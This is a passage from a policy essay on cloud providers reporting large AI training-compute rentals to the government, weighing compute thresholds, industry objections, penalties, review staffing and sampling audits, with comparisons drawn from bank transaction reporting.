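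Nobody has adjusted the threshold for CTRs, so banks file millions of them a year, and investigators open few. The number of AI models above a fixed threshold could grow much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ operations in 2020 but released over 40 in 2023. In separate work on the number of future models, Epoch AI concludes that any rule based on training compute must either handle many models or raise its threshold over time.

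This conflicts with the advice of Egan and Heim, who expect that more efficient training may call for a lower threshold. Epoch AI is concerned with the number of models a rule covers, and Egan and Heim with how dangerous the models below the threshold could be. Both problems can grow at the same time. A higher threshold limits the number of notices but misses models trained more efficiently, while a lower one covers more of those models but produces more notices.

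Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly test models' performance and adjust the threshold when a new model matches the previous best with less computing. If developers could reach the same scores with half the operations, for instance, the panel might halve the threshold. This would keep the rule tied to what models can do, but it wouldn't limit the number of notices. The government would have to hire more readers or accept missing some capable models.

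### What cloud companies object to

The industry's main legal objection to both kinds of report is the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Voci says Commerce never explained how its proposal fitted with that law. The exception in the Cloud Security Act is meant for suspected misuse, so it might not cover an automatic notice about a customer nobody suspects. Congress would probably have to write a separate exception for notices.

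Companies also fear losing business. Voci points out that banks everywhere follow broadly similar identity rules, while foreign cloud providers generally don't verify their customers. A German carmaker that dislikes American reports could move to a European provider. This is a serious argument against identity checks on every foreign account, but a weaker one against a notice that affects a few dozen customers, especially one that contains only the customer's name, the amount of computing and the type of chip. Under the 2024 proposal, notices would also include details of training practices and past security breaches, which providers often don't have.

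Another objection is that dishonest customers will lie. ITIF expects them to use stolen identities, shell companies and accounts bought from other people. This objection is convincing for small rentals, because a stolen credit card can pay for a few servers. But a customer renting 20,000 chips has to negotiate a contract and pay many millions of dollars, which gives the provider more chances to find out who it is. A well-funded shell company could still get through, so a notice with a false name on it may be worth little until somebody checks who owns the company.

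ITIF also complains that a threshold makes everyone above it a suspect. That objection would apply better to a duty to report suspicion. An automatic notice needn't imply that anyone has done wrong, just as a CTR doesn't imply that a shop is laundering money.

### Choices that would avoid the banks' problems

The record of bank reporting suggests starting with a narrow trigger. The duty to report could apply to new training runs by foreign customers that use advanced chips and exceed a high number of operations within six months. The rule should leave out the words "could result" and, as Voci asked, exempt small adjustments to existing models (fine-tuning). Providers could still choose to report suspicions about smaller customers.

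Penalties should depend on what the provider can know. The government can reasonably fine a provider that fails to send a notice about a rental recorded in its own bills. If a provider looks into a suspicion, finds a reasonable explanation and decides in good faith not to report it, the law should protect that decision as well as a decision to report. Otherwise providers would soon start filing voluntary reports defensively. To qualify for the protection, a provider should have to write a short note of what it checked, so that it can't claim good faith without having looked. Like banks, providers would then have to write up some decisions not to report, but for far fewer customers.

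Someone also needs to read the reports by a deadline. A limit like Britain's seven working days for consent requests would suit a run that may last only weeks. A small office could meet it, since two people could handle 60 notices a year if each took a week of work. The office would need engineers who understand training runs and staff who can trace a company's owners. It would also need the power to order a provider to pause a run, because reading a report quickly would not be enough to stop one.

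With so few notices, the office could tell providers the result of each one, unless secrecy prevented it. Voluntary reports might be more numerous, so it could investigate a random sample of them and share the results. Finding dangerous rentals that providers failed to flag is harder. In the first invented case, there is one among about 9,500 unreported rentals, and a random check of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

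*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a sampling method that could help. AI companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. Each account would describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company says don't make its models more capable, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. An auditor could sample unreported cloud rentals in the same way, so that a rental of 20,000 chips would be 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as one of 20 chips for the same period. This would catch providers that fail to report large customers, though not a small customer with a dangerous plan.

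Finally, the reporting duty should expire on a set date unless the government can show that it works. ITIF wanted Commerce to drop the reports, but asked it to at least set criteria and collect baseline data for a review. Gottheimer's January draft, U.S. Congress (2026), includes a weaker version. Commerce would report to Congress one year after the law passed and then annually for five more years, and would brief Congress on the law's effectiveness within 180 days of the last report. The briefing could therefore come six and a half years after the law passed. If the computing power used to train the largest models kept growing fourfold a year, a rate Epoch AI has used in its projections, it would be about 8,000 times as great by then.

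A review after two years would be more useful. Commerce could publish how many notices it received, how soon staff read them, how many led to a question, and how many led it to stop a run or learn something it didn't already know. FinCEN still lacks most of these figures for SARs, but a new office could record them from the first notice it receives.
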